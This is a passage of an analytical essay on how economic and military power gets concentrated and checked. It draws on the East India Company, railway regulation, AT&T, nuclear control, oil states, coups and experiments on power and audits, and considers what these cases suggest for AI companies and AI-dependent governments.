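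The leader can also influence the rates. It can lower d by keeping its methods secret or signing exclusive contracts for chips. Governments can raise d through competition law or by paying for public research, and they can lower it with export controls or secrecy rules. The English Parliament raised the equivalent rate for Atlantic trade when it blocked the crown's monopolies and left the trade open to merchants, which it could do because it was already strong enough to refuse the king. In Spain and Portugal, the crown kept the trade for itself, and nobody had the power to take it away.

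## Historical cases of control over earlier technologies and companies

The English Parliament kept the Atlantic trade open, but in Asia it protected the East India Company's monopoly for more than a century, and the Company came to rule much of India. The Company, America's railways and telephones, and the first nuclear weapons are very different cases, but the three earlier questions apply to each: how an actor gained its power, what it did with that power, and what constrained it. A fourth question for these historical cases is what finally changed the distribution of power.

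Cases like these can show that a mechanism has operated, for example that a company has bought protection by lending money to a government. But they cannot show how often it operates, because there are only a few of them, and they are famous because the power involved was extreme or its end was dramatic. Companies whose influence faded quietly are seldom written about. Several things also changed at once in each case, so it is hard to say how much any one of them mattered.

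### The East India Company

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly over English trade from the Cape of Good Hope to the Straits of Magellan. This legal power was fragile. As Bogart (2017) explains in *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England*, the monarch could cancel the privileges with two years' notice. James I and Charles I licensed rival traders, and the Company paid for protection with gifts and loans. In 1641 Charles took its stock of pepper, worth £63,283, as a forced loan, and the Company recovered only about half of the money.

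The East India Company also needed allies in government to keep its monopoly. In 1695 the House of Commons investigated claims that the Company had spent more than £200,000 to influence the king and members of Parliament (MPs). Two years later the king wanted money for a war with France. The Company offered to lend £500,000, but a rival syndicate offered £2 million at twice the interest rate and won the trade. The two companies later merged. The monopoly became secure only in the mid-eighteenth century, which Bogart attributes to stable governments that could borrow from the public. Because these governments no longer needed emergency loans from the Company, they could more easily keep their promises to it.

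The Company then acquired de facto power on a much larger scale. Its army defeated the Nawab of Bengal at Plassey in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. *The Corporation That Changed the World* (Robins, 2012) describes how weavers had to sell to the Company's agents once the Nawab could no longer restrain its traders, by one estimate at 15 to 40 per cent below the market price. One group of weavers petitioned the Company's authorities in Calcutta in 1767 and won a higher price, but the local agent ignored the order and threatened to arrest them. During the famine of 1769–70 the Company kept collecting taxes and even raised the rate. Estimates of the death toll range from 1.2 million to 10 million.

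The East India Company's directors were accountable under one of Grant and Keohane's two models of accountability but not the other. They answered to the shareholders who had entrusted them with power, but the people of Bengal, who were affected by that power, had no forum in which to hold them to account. In March 1771, the month a London magazine reported the miseries of the Bengal famine, the shareholders voted themselves a dividend of 12.5 per cent.

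Parliament intervened when the Company ran out of money in 1772. It lent £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act of 1773, which let it nominate three of the five members of a new governing council in Bengal and let ministers read the Company's incoming letters from India. The Act also doubled the shareholding needed to vote, which disenfranchised 1,246 of the 2,153 shareholders. Robins thinks this made it easier for a few rich men returning from India to take over the Company. From 1784, a Board of Control of six government appointees could monitor and direct the Company's policy, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company*. The Company now answered to a forum with real powers, but that forum also wanted India's revenue, and conquest continued.

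Writers disagree about how much of Parliament the Company controlled. The historian William Dalrymple, in DT Next's *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*, says around 40 per cent of MPs owned its stock in the early 1770s. Gautam Mukunda, a Bloomberg columnist, writes in The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* (2026) that nearly a quarter of the Commons in that decade held its stock or drew its pay. These figures conflict, because Mukunda's group includes all the stockholders and so should be at least as large as Dalrymple's. Bogart counts only MPs who represented the Company's interests, and finds that they rose from 10 per cent of the Commons in 1784 to 15 per cent in 1805. Even that may overstate the Company's influence. About 45 MPs in the late 1780s were "nabobs", men who had made fortunes in the Company's service, but they never acted together as an interest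 group, according to *The East India Company and Religion, 1698-1858*.

The East India Company's influence in Parliament depended more on whether its MPs supported the government than on how many it had. In April 1812 it had 89 MPs, and 57 per cent of them supported the government. After the assassination of the prime minister, Spencer Perceval, and an election, it still had 87, but only 28 per cent supported the new government. In 1813 Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India. Bogart also cites 130 petitions for open trade from merchants and manufacturers, led by Liverpool and Manchester, and a collapse in customs revenue from Indian goods. Revenue from Chinese tea was still growing, and Parliament left the China monopoly in place until 1833.

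According to Banglapedia's *India Act, 1858*, successive charter acts had reduced the Company to a shadow of its former self by 1853. Nationalisation after the Indian rebellion of 1857 therefore completed an 85-year process. UK Parliament's *An Act for the better Government of India* transferred the Company's territories, revenues and powers of government to the Crown. It let the Company's directors choose seven of the fifteen members of the first advisory council, kept the London staff, and charged the councillors' salaries to Indian taxpayers. Indians could not remove the people in London who held power over them, either before or after the transfer.

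### American railways and regulatory capture

In the decades after the Civil War, many American farmers had only one railway that could take their crops to market. It could charge them more for a short journey than it charged for a longer one on which it had competitors. Railways could also give secret rebates to large shippers such as Standard Oil, and free passes to legislators and judges. Several states passed laws to control rates. In 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate journeys that crossed their borders, and the next year Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the first federal regulatory commission. The law that created it required reasonable, published rates. It banned rebates and pooling, in which railways shared out traffic or revenue to avoid competing.

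Some railway men soon saw advantages in the Commission. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who became US attorney general the next year, advised a railway president not to seek its abolition. In an early description of regulatory capture, he reasoned that the Commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and that it would come to share the railways' view as it got older.

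In 1971 the economist George Stigler published a theory of why regulation tends to serve the regulated industry. The state can subsidise an industry, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes and fix prices, so firms have good reason to seek control over how it uses these powers. The few firms in an industry also organise more easily than their millions of customers, because each firm has a lot at stake while each customer loses only a little. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day* (2018), Stigler allowed that regulation may be "thrust upon" an industry, but held that as a rule it is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". According to ProMarket (2022), the idea came from his earlier study of electricity with Claire Friedland, which found no evidence that regulation had lowered prices for consumers. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler,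 "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

In one test of his theory, Stigler examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were beginning to take freight from the railways. He expected stricter limits where trucks were a greater threat to railways and looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, and the data fitted both expectations.

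The ICC's history as a whole fits the theory less well. Farmers and merchants had demanded the law of 1887, and it banned the pooling that many railway managers wanted to keep. The Commission was weak in its early years mainly because of the courts. The railways won fifteen of the sixteen ICC cases that reached the Supreme Court between 1887 and 1905. After Congress gave it power over maximum rates in 1906, the Commission acted in a way that would be unlikely for a captured regulator, repeatedly refusing or trimming the rate increases that railways requested, even though the railways' costs were rising.

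Capture describes later decades better. In 1935 Congress put interstate trucking under the Interstate Commerce Commission, with the railways' support, and the Commission then restricted entry into trucking for more than forty years. The established trucking firms came to like the restrictions and fought to keep them, but Congress deregulated the industry in 1980. Their defeat is evidence against the view that industries simply get the regulation they want.

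A ProMarket essay that admires Stigler's article still lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness. The economist Sam Peltzman offers a milder version of the theory, described in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), in which a rule can benefit the public overall and still favour big firms. For example, large companies can afford to prove that a new drug is safe and effective much more easily than small ones can. That version seems more useful for AI, where a good safety rule might also protect the largest developers. Evidence that large firms gain from a rule does not show that the rule is bad or that those firms wrote it.

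### The telephone monopoly

American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) grew out of Alexander Graham Bell's company, whose power came from his patents. The patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and by 1907 independent companies had about half the country's telephones. AT&T bought many of its rivals and refused to connect others to its long-distance lines. Its president, Theodore Vail, argued that the country needed a single telephone system and that public regulation could replace competition. In 1913, under threat of an antitrust suit, AT&T agreed to connect the independents and to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, but it remained dominant for another seventy years.

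AT&T's regulators did not always restrain it. The company forbade customers to attach other firms' equipment to their telephones, including the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep conversations private. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had taken over telephone regulation from the ICC in 1934, sided with AT&T, but a federal appeals court overruled the FCC in 1956. That same year, AT&T settled another antitrust case by agreeing to stay out of most other industries and to license its nearly 8,000 existing patents, mostly without royalties. The economist Martin Watzinger and colleagues later found that the settlement increased innovation based on those patents, mainly outside telecommunications. In the earlier model of a developer's lead, this means the settlement raised the rate of diffusion.

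By then microwave radio could carry long-distance calls without a national network of wires. The FCC let a small company, MCI, enter the market in 1969, and in 1974 the Justice Department sued to break AT&T up. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, wanted the government to drop the case because the armed forces relied on AT&T's network. The East India Company had received similar protection when Britain needed the company to defend India against the French. The US government persisted with the AT&T case, and at the start of 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional firms. One of the seven bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name.

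The most forceful challenges to AT&T came from the courts and the Justice Department, which did not regulate it day to day. That suggests that more than one body should be able to challenge a powerful company, in case its main regulator comes to share its view. Breaking up AT&T also became much easier once rivals had a practical way to compete.

### Nuclear weapons, 1942 to the 1950s

The state itself held the power over nuclear weapons. *Tech governance shaped by humans*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, contrasts nuclear arms, which stayed under central control from early research to maturity, with newer technologies whose control is dispersed from the start. The US Army took charge of the atomic bomb project in 1942 and spent about $2 billion on it. Secrecy left almost everyone who might have questioned the decision to use the bomb unable to do so. Congress voted the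 money, although very few members knew what it was for. Harry Truman was vice president for almost three months without learning the details, and he received a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945. Leo Szilard, one of the project's physicists, collected about 70 signatures on a petition urging restraint in using the bomb on Japan, but it never reached Truman.

After the Second World War, scientists campaigned against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead gave control to five civilians, the Atomic Energy Commission, overseen by a joint committee of Congress. The Act gave the government ownership of all material that could fuel a bomb. It also made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and ended cooperation with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb.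 So the law provided for oversight, but few people outside government knew enough to judge whether that oversight was working. The Commission also had to promote nuclear power while regulating its safety, a conflict that Congress ended only in 1974, when it abolished the Commission.

The most ambitious attempt to share control was a plan to put atomic energy under international control. A group under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, published it in March 1946.

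1. The same uranium and many of the same plants serve both reactors and bombs.
2. Inspectors would therefore have to judge what a government intended to do with its plants, which they could not do reliably.
3. An international authority should own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself, leaving only safer activities to individual countries.
4. A national enrichment plant would then be a violation in itself, whatever its owner claimed, and other countries would have time to respond.
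5. The United States would give up its knowledge and its bombs in stages as the system came into operation.

The plan contained no punishments, because its writers thought early warning would protect countries better than a treaty's threats. Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present it to the United Nations, and Baruch added penalties that no country could veto. The Soviet Union proposed instead that states first ban and destroy all nuclear weapons and then discuss how to enforce the ban. It also insisted on keeping its Security Council veto. Each side wanted the other to give up its main advantage first, and nobody could guarantee that the side that did so would get anything in return. This is the same commitment problem that arose between a king and his subjects, but between states. A UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, but the Soviet Union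 and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

Baruch often gets the blame, and his demand about the veto made refusal easy, but the original plan would probably have failed too. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the plan would have required him to let foreigners run key industries on Soviet territory. The United States was also asking a rival to stop while only the United States had bombs, which is the harder lesson for anyone who proposes a similar body for AI.

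The Soviet Union ended the American monopoly by testing a bomb in August 1949. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, had thought the Soviets might need up to twenty years. Espionage, notably by the physicist Klaus Fuchs, helped them, as did Soviet science and the knowledge that a bomb could work. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. Each nuclear power now had others to fear, which restrained it to some extent, but citizens gained no more control over the leaders who could use the weapons. The spread of the bomb also increased the number of governments that could start a nuclear war.

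### Does it matter who directs a technology?

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who helped develop the model of institutions in the previous section, apply a similar argument to a thousand years of technology in *Power and Progress* (2023). They reject the idea that rising productivity eventually makes everyone better off. Wages rise when a technology creates new tasks that employers need people to do, and when workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. A technology that only replaces or monitors workers may provide neither the tasks nor the bargaining power. The kind of technology a society gets depends on whose ideas and interests guide its development.

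One of Acemoglu and Johnson's examples is the medieval watermill, which raised output but mostly benefited landlords and the Church. Their most important example is industrial Britain. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker there rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Wages then grew much faster, and Acemoglu and Johnson credit new kinds of work, such as railway jobs, along with trade unions and wider voting rights.

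The wage figures are disputed. Gregory Clark, another economic historian, finds larger and earlier gains for workers. War, bad harvests and a fast-growing population could also have held wages down, regardless of how factory owners used their machines. As a remedy, Acemoglu and Johnson want governments to steer research towards technologies that help workers, but it is difficult to know in advance which ones will. Spreadsheets, for example, replaced a lot of clerical calculation but also made financial analysts more useful. Companies could also capture the government bodies that steer research, as Stigler argued they do with regulators.

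The criticism of the remedy seems stronger than the criticism of the history. Even if British workers gained earlier than Acemoglu and Johnson believe, institutions still affected how much they gained. The 1956 settlement with AT&T also suggests that governments can change who benefits from a technology without predicting its future, since the Justice Department didn't have to know what other companies would do with Bell's patents.

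### What the comparisons with AI companies leave out

Several writers have compared AI companies with the East India Company. In The Star, Mukunda points out that the Company minted coins, levied taxes, ran courts and commanded about 260,000 soldiers, and that executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind recently attended a G7 summit as if they were heads of government. Allison Stanger, in Berkman Klein Center's *AI Raj* (2025), sees technology firms as repeating the colonisation of India, but much faster. Dalrymple applies the comparison to large technology companies in general, arguing that they are taking on the powers of a state and that their lobbying and closeness to government distort politics at home. He cites Ukraine's reliance on Elon Musk's Starlink satellites for military communications as one example.

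A government's dependence on a company is the strongest part of the comparison, because it protected both the East India Company and AT&T for years. Other parts are weaker. DT Next compares Nvidia's market value of over $5 trillion with Germany's gross domestic product, but market value is the price of all a company's shares, while gross domestic product is what a country produces in a year. Mukunda claims that power, unlike wealth, is zero-sum. This is true of what Mann calls distributive power, but not of collective power. Mukunda also concedes that no company is monopolising AI yet.

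The biggest difference is that the Company could compel people. A weaver in Bengal could not take his cloth elsewhere, whereas most chatbot users can switch to a different chatbot. AI companies also operate under governments that can still overrule them. Dalrymple reports that the US president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after it refused to drop its restrictions on military use. That dispute differs from Parliament's attempt to restrain the Company's violence in 1773, because the US government wanted restraints removed.

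In one respect, AI companies are harder to control than the East India Company was. Its charter came up for renewal every ten or twenty years, so its opponents knew when they could press for changes, and they did so in 1813. Modern company law lets firms exist indefinitely without a government's permission. This prevents rulers from selling monopolies to their friends, but it also leaves legislatures with no fixed occasion to renegotiate with an AI company. The nearest substitutes are public contracts and permits for data centres, which cover only part of what the company does.

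## Studies of rulers who do not need their people

Many arguments about AI and power rest on the historical claim that governments answer to their people because they need their taxes, labour and military service. If AI could supply all three, governments could stop answering to them. Selectorate theory gives a reason to expect this, but it is not evidence that this has ever happened. No government yet relies on AI in this way, so the evidence has to come from similar cases, mainly states funded by oil, a Congolese city whose government began to tax its residents, and armies whose soldiers had to choose a side.

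### Oil and democracy

Oil often sells for far more than it costs to extract. Economists call the surplus a rent, and a state funded by rents instead of taxes is called a rentier state. Its ruler can keep taxes low, which gives people less reason to ask what he does with the money. He can also buy support with jobs and subsidies, or pay for a larger army.

In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross tested whether oil hinders democracy, using data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country from 0 to 10 (most democratic) and compared the score with the country's oil exports five years earlier as a share of its economy. He controlled for income, religion, membership of the OECD group of rich countries and the country's previous score. He estimated that oil lowered the score by 1.5 points in a country as reliant on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995. Other minerals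 had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. That fits the theory, because farming employs many people and brings the state little rent.

Taxes explained only a small part of the effect. When Ross accounted for the share of government revenue that came from taxes on goods, incomes and profits, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17 per cent. Oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces, so some of these governments may have used force to resist demands for democracy.

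The main weakness is that Ross mostly compared different countries, and Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. Treating the Arabian Peninsula as a special case reduced the estimated effect of oil by about 60 per cent. When he compared countries only with their own past, the effect was no longer statistically significant, as he reported in a footnote.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo based their 2011 challenge on that kind of comparison. Using data from 1800 to 2006, they tested whether countries became less democratic as their own oil income rose. Across 163 countries they found no such tendency, and the estimated effect of oil on democracy was slightly positive. They also plotted the histories of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. Resources appeared to have made eight of these countries less democratic and to have helped democracy in 19, while the other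 26 showed no clear pattern.

Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and objected that the 53 histories had no control group. Oil countries did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but the increase was larger in countries without oil. They also argued that most of those two centuries could not test the theory. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the 1970s a few foreign companies took most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies. By one estimate, that raised the governments' share of profits from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

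The difference between countries with and without oil appears only after that change. The table shows the average yearly chance of a democratic transition. A country counts as an oil producer if its oil income exceeded $100 per person.

| Years | Without oil | With oil |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

At the later rates, a country without oil would have about a 31 per cent chance of a transition within ten years, and a country with oil about 15 per cent. For countries with more than $500 of oil income per person, the yearly chance after 1980 was only 0.74 per cent.

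Other estimates in the same paper are smaller. With 1980 as the turning point, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's score by one point out of 100 over five years. Moving the turning point to 1984 raised the loss to 4.7 points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on a date that nobody can fix precisely. Andersen and Ross admit they cannot prove that nationalisation was the cause. Ross was also defending his own earlier finding, although he and Andersen used their opponents' data and most of their methods.

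In Latin America, however, dictatorships were more likely to become democracies if they had oil, according to a finding by the political scientist Thad Dunning that appears in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* Dunning argues that where wealth is very unequal, the rich resist democracy because they expect poor voters to tax them, and that oil revenue reduces this threat. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that elites in nineteenth-century Britain conceded the vote because they feared revolution, whereas in Dunning's account elites were more willing to concede it because they had less to lose.

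Ross (2013) concluded in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* that there was robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer, while acknowledging that the research still had unresolved puzzles. This claim seems right for the period since about 1980, but the evidence does not support the broader claim that any government with its own source of income becomes less democratic.

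### Asking people to pay

Oil countries differ from others in so many ways that even a good comparison leaves doubts about the effect of taxation itself. The Middle East scholar John Waterbury, for example, saw little evidence that taxes in the region had ever led people to demand an account of how rulers spent the money. He argued that harsh taxes produced revolts but not pressure for democracy.

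Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* tests the link more directly, using an experiment in a property tax campaign in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016 the provincial government chose at random which neighbourhoods its collectors would visit. They went from door to door, gave each property a tax number and asked the owner to pay on the spot. In the other neighbourhoods, owners were still supposed to go to the tax ministry themselves, and almost nobody did. The analysis covers 356 neighbourhoods.

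The campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1 to 11.6 per cent. The government then invited residents from both groups to meetings with senior officials and gave them anonymous forms for assessing its performance. Residents of taxed neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a meeting or hand in a form, an increase of 31 per cent. Residents had to put the form in a box in the city centre, and the average participant gave up about a day's household income in fares and time, so the increase reflects a change in behaviour, not only in what people told an interviewer.

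Participation was higher among people who had been registered as taxpayers, but those who paid were no more active than those who did not. At the meetings, many people demanded better services in exchange for future payment, and one complained that the government was doing nothing about erosion, "so why should we pay?" Weigel thinks bargaining explains most of the increase, though people who had already paid could no longer threaten to withhold the money. The campaign may also have persuaded residents that the government was capable enough to be worth petitioning. Property tax made up just under 5 per cent of the province's revenue, so the government hardly depended on the people making these demands.

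Weigel left one district out of the experiment because of fighting, and the government cancelled later meetings when security worsened, so only 1,934 of the 2,913 people in the final survey received invitations. A larger limitation is that the experiment measured citizens' actions but not officials' responses. In Bovens's terms, residents could question the government, but the experiment gave them no way to impose consequences. The campaign also introduced a tax where almost nobody had paid one before. People who have voted and paid taxes all their lives might keep participating in politics even if the taxes stopped.

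*Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler, 2013) compared taxes with windfalls, such as oil money, in an experiment with 1,863 citizens in Indonesia, run as part of a public awareness campaign. The experiment varied how much the campaign emphasised taxes as a source of government revenue and what people learned about public spending. Postcards to the government were one measure of political action. According to the Center for Global Development's *Do Aid or Oil Revenue Windfalls Really Undermine Accountability?*, citizens were more motivated to monitor and punish a government when they paid taxes.

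Paler's study is weaker evidence about taxation than the Kananga campaign, because changing how people think about public money is different from asking them for money. When other researchers reran the analysis with Paler's data and code, they reproduced seven of the eight claims they checked, four of them only approximately, according to FORRT, a project that tracks replications. An unsigned summary by PoliSciData adds that the difference between taxes and windfalls disappeared once people knew how the government spent the money. If so, publishing clear accounts could make up for some of the public attention that a government loses when it stops taxing people. According to ICTD, a tax research centre, there is considerable evidence overall that taxation encourages participation.

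### Soldiers who have to choose

Money alone does not protect a ruler whose own army wants him gone. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination problem. Most officers want to be on the winning side and to avoid fighting one another, so each tries to guess what the others will do.

Suppose an officer values siding with a surviving government at 3, siding with a successful coup at 2, and being on the losing side at 0. If p is the chance that the coup will succeed, he joins it when 2p is greater than 3(1 − p), that is, when p is above 0.6. So although he prefers the government, he will desert it if he expects enough of his colleagues to do so. Plotters rush to the radio station because a confident broadcast that the coup has already succeeded can persuade enough officers to join for it to succeed. Governments can use the same method. In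 February 1981, King Juan Carlos of Spain appeared on television in uniform to oppose a coup, and most of the army stayed in its barracks.

Singh interviewed participants in ten coup attempts in Ghana and collected data on attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000. About two-thirds of the attempts led by the most senior officers succeeded, compared with fewer than a third of those from the lowest ranks. He attributes the difference to the generals' ability to shape what everyone else expects. Generals also have more troops and better information, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of expectations. The interviews have a different weakness, since people who took part in a coup have reasons to describe it flatteringly. They are still useful because they describe how officers made up their minds, which success rates cannot show.

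The power of one conscientious soldier is limited for the same reason. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and the army went ahead. Mass refusal restrains a ruler much more than one person's refusal, but it depends on each soldier believing that others will refuse too.

Rulers try to make that coordination harder by counterbalancing, which means setting up presidential guards, militarised police or militias outside the army's chain of command. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), Erica De Bruin studied security forces in 110 countries over fifty years and found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who had such forces. But counterbalancing did not reliably prevent coup attempts, and creating a new rival force could provoke one. In Ghana, army officers resented Kwame Nkrumah's favoured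 guard regiment and overthrew him in 1966. Dividing the security forces also gives both sides the means to keep fighting, so a failed coup can become a civil war.

Rulers who expect a coup are especially likely to create these forces, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. De Bruin's finding also concerns the ruler's survival. A presidential guard that can protect an elected government from the army can equally protect a dictator from everyone else. Similarly, giving different AI systems to different security agencies could stop a general from taking over without helping the public.

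### Military service and the vote

The belief that fighting for a country earns a man the vote is much older than the research on it. Swedish reformers campaigned for "one man, one vote, one gun", and in 1918 Britain gave the vote to almost all men over 21, and to men as young as 19 who had served in the war. John Ferejohn and Frances Rosenbluth argue in *Forged Through Fire* that elites conceded political rights when they needed large numbers of men to fight.

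History only partly supports a link between military service and the vote. Prussia conscripted men from 1814, but until 1918 it weighted votes in state elections by how much tax each man paid. Russia introduced general conscription in 1874 and had no elected national parliament until 1906. New Zealand gave the vote to all men in 1879 and to women in 1893 without conscription. The United States drafted Black men in both world wars while southern states kept most Black citizens from voting. North Korea conscripts much of its population and offers no real vote. In Britain, the First World War also coincided with a stronger labour movement and fear of revolution, so military service alone does not explain why the vote was extended.

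There is better evidence on the narrower question of how people respond when the state demands something of them. The United States used a lottery to decide which young men to draft for Vietnam, and Tiffany Davenport compared the parents of men with different numbers. Parents whose sons were more likely to be called up voted at a higher rate in 1972, especially in towns that had already lost someone in the war. As in Kananga, people took more interest in politics when the state made demands on them. But these parents already had the vote, so the study cannot show why governments grant it.

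The end of conscription in several democracies offers modest reassurance that rights can outlast the need that may have helped to create them. The United States stopped drafting men in 1973, and France and Germany later suspended conscription, but none of them took away their citizens' right to vote. However, half a century is a short time to judge by, and these countries still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers.

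### Governments funded by AI and defended by machines

The oil studies apply most directly to an authoritarian government that takes a large share of the profits from AI. They suggest that the money would help it survive, though the effect is uncertain and perhaps small in any one year. If Andersen and Ross are right about the 1970s, much depends on who collects the profits. A state that left them with private companies would resemble an oil producer before nationalisation, and the political danger would come more from the companies. Nationalising the leading AI developer might prevent that danger but create the rentier state's problem.

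A government funded by taxes on a few AI companies would also differ from one funded by oil it owned. Unlike an oilfield, a company may be able to move its staff and some of its computing abroad, so its managers could become members of the ruler's winning coalition. AI companies also need customers. If most of those customers were ordinary people, the state's income would still depend on people having money to spend. That dependence would be weaker if the customers were mainly other companies and governments.

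Norway shows that oil's effect on democracy depends on a country's conditions before production begins. It had a strong parliament and votes for all adults long before it began pumping oil in 1971. The state takes most of the profits, saves much of the money in a public fund and still taxes residents heavily, and Norway has stayed democratic. Starting income also matters in Ross's original estimates. In a country of twenty million people, an oilfield producing $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score by 0.93 points if the average income were $800, but by only 0.16 if it were $8,000. Andersen and Ross cite other studies that find no average effect of oil on existing democracies.

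Anyone who uses oil to predict that AI will destroy established democracies, an argument some writers call the "intelligence curse", therefore has to explain why Norway is not the better guide. Norway may differ because it still needs its people. Oil replaced part of its tax revenue, but the country still relied on nurses, teachers and engineers to keep it running and on conscripts to help defend it. AI might replace taxpayers, workers and soldiers in the same decade, a combination that does not appear in any of these studies. The effect could then be larger than anything in the oil data, but that is a conjecture about how the three kinds of dependence interact.

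There are no cases of automated forces to study. The nearest precedents may be armies recruited from outsiders. Bahrain, an oil-producing monarchy, hires many of its police and soldiers from Pakistan, Jordan and other countries, and they helped to put down mass protests in 2011. Saudi troops also arrived to support the government, so the case cannot show that local recruits would have refused to suppress the protests.

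Singh's account gives a better reason for concern. Automation would replace soldiers, who watch what other units do and can be persuaded by a broadcast to change sides, with machines that all follow the same commander. That would make a mutiny harder, including one against an elected government. It would also let a president who refused to leave office use force without first convincing thousands of soldiers that he was going to win. He would still depend on whoever could retrain the machines, but a few engineers would be much easier to watch than an army.

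## Experiments on power holders, audits and AI systems

A ruler whose machines obey him is restrained mainly by his own character and by anyone who can still check what he does. History is a poor guide to how much each matters, because people who win power differ from people who never seek it. Experimenters can avoid this problem, though only on a small scale, by assigning power or oversight at random.

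### Giving people power over money

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave Swiss business students real power over small sums. In the first experiment, they randomly chose 162 of 478 students as leaders. Each leader decided once, anonymously, how to divide money with followers in the same room. By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower 190. The leader could give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 at a cost of 60 to the follower. Some leaders had three followers, and some had a fourth option that gave them an extra 150 points and cost their followers 180.

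A leader with one follower and three options had an estimated 39 per cent chance of choosing to gain at the group's expense. Having three followers raised the chance to 61 per cent, a fourth option raised it to 59 per cent, and both together raised it to 78 per cent.

The second experiment lasted fifteen rounds. Before assigning roles, the researchers asked everyone what a responsible leader should do, and announced that only 3 per cent had chosen the selfish option. They then gave 72 of the 168 leaders two more followers after round five and the most lucrative option after round ten. Among leaders who had not endorsed the selfish option, 47 per cent of those with little power never used it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19 per cent of those with more power. Leaders who scored high on an honesty questionnaire were less selfish at first, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that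 honesty protected them from the effect of power. Power had a larger effect on leaders with more testosterone, but this result comes from a single sample.

The experiments show that people with more scope to profit at others' expense do so more often, but they do not quite show that power changes people's character. Most of the increase in the second experiment came after round ten, when the possible gain from selfishness (G in the earlier inequality) tripled. Leaders with three followers also spread the 60-point loss among them, so each follower lost only 20, which may have made the leaders feel less guilty. The distinction between opportunity and character matters for institutions because a company can limit what its chief executive can take more easily than it can find one whom power does not affect.

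Some of the best-known research on whether power corrupts has not held up. In the 1971 Stanford prison experiment, students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners, but the researcher Thibault Le Texier found in the archives that the experimenters had coached the guards. When the psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher ran a similar study with the BBC, the guards were reluctant to use their power. Many other studies only ask people to remember having power. One influential result was that such memories make people worse at seeing another person's point of view, but Many Labs 3, a replication project at about twenty universities, found no such effect in 2016. Bendahan and colleagues improved on these studies by using real power and real money. The same team ran both of their experiments with similar students, so the second is not an independent replication of the first.

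### Having to justify a decision

The leaders in these games did not have to explain their decisions to anyone. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on people who do, and concluded in 1999 that having to explain a decision improves judgment only under certain conditions. People think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be interested in how people reach the decision rather than how it turns out.

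When people know the views of the audience they must answer to, they tend to adopt those views, which saves effort. When they have already committed themselves, they tend to look for reasons they were right. Even under good conditions, accountability mainly corrects errors that come from too little thought. In some experiments, people who expected to justify a prediction gave more weight to irrelevant details, and their predictions got worse.

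In the earlier example of a model release, the chief executive set the date before the board had questioned anyone. Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests that he would then use the board meeting to defend the date. An earlier meeting with directors whose opinions he could not predict might have improved the decision. But most of this research used laboratory tasks with little at stake. Someone who expects to gain a lot from an abuse may think about it carefully and still commit it, so deterring him requires consequences.

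### Road audits in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages on Java that were about to surface a dirt road with public money. A typical village received about $8,800, which more than doubled what its local government could spend that year. Each project normally had a 4 per cent chance of an audit by a government agency. Olken selected 283 villages at random, and their officials learned before construction began that their project was certain to be audited.

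To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads, checked local prices and asked villagers what the project had paid its workers. They compared their estimate of the cost with the village's accounts. In villages without a guaranteed audit, 27.7 per cent of reported spending on the roads was missing, compared with 19.2 per cent in villages with one. In other versions of the analysis, the reduction was between 4.8 and 9.1 percentage points. The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors made, since villages they visited only after construction improved as much as those they also visited during it.

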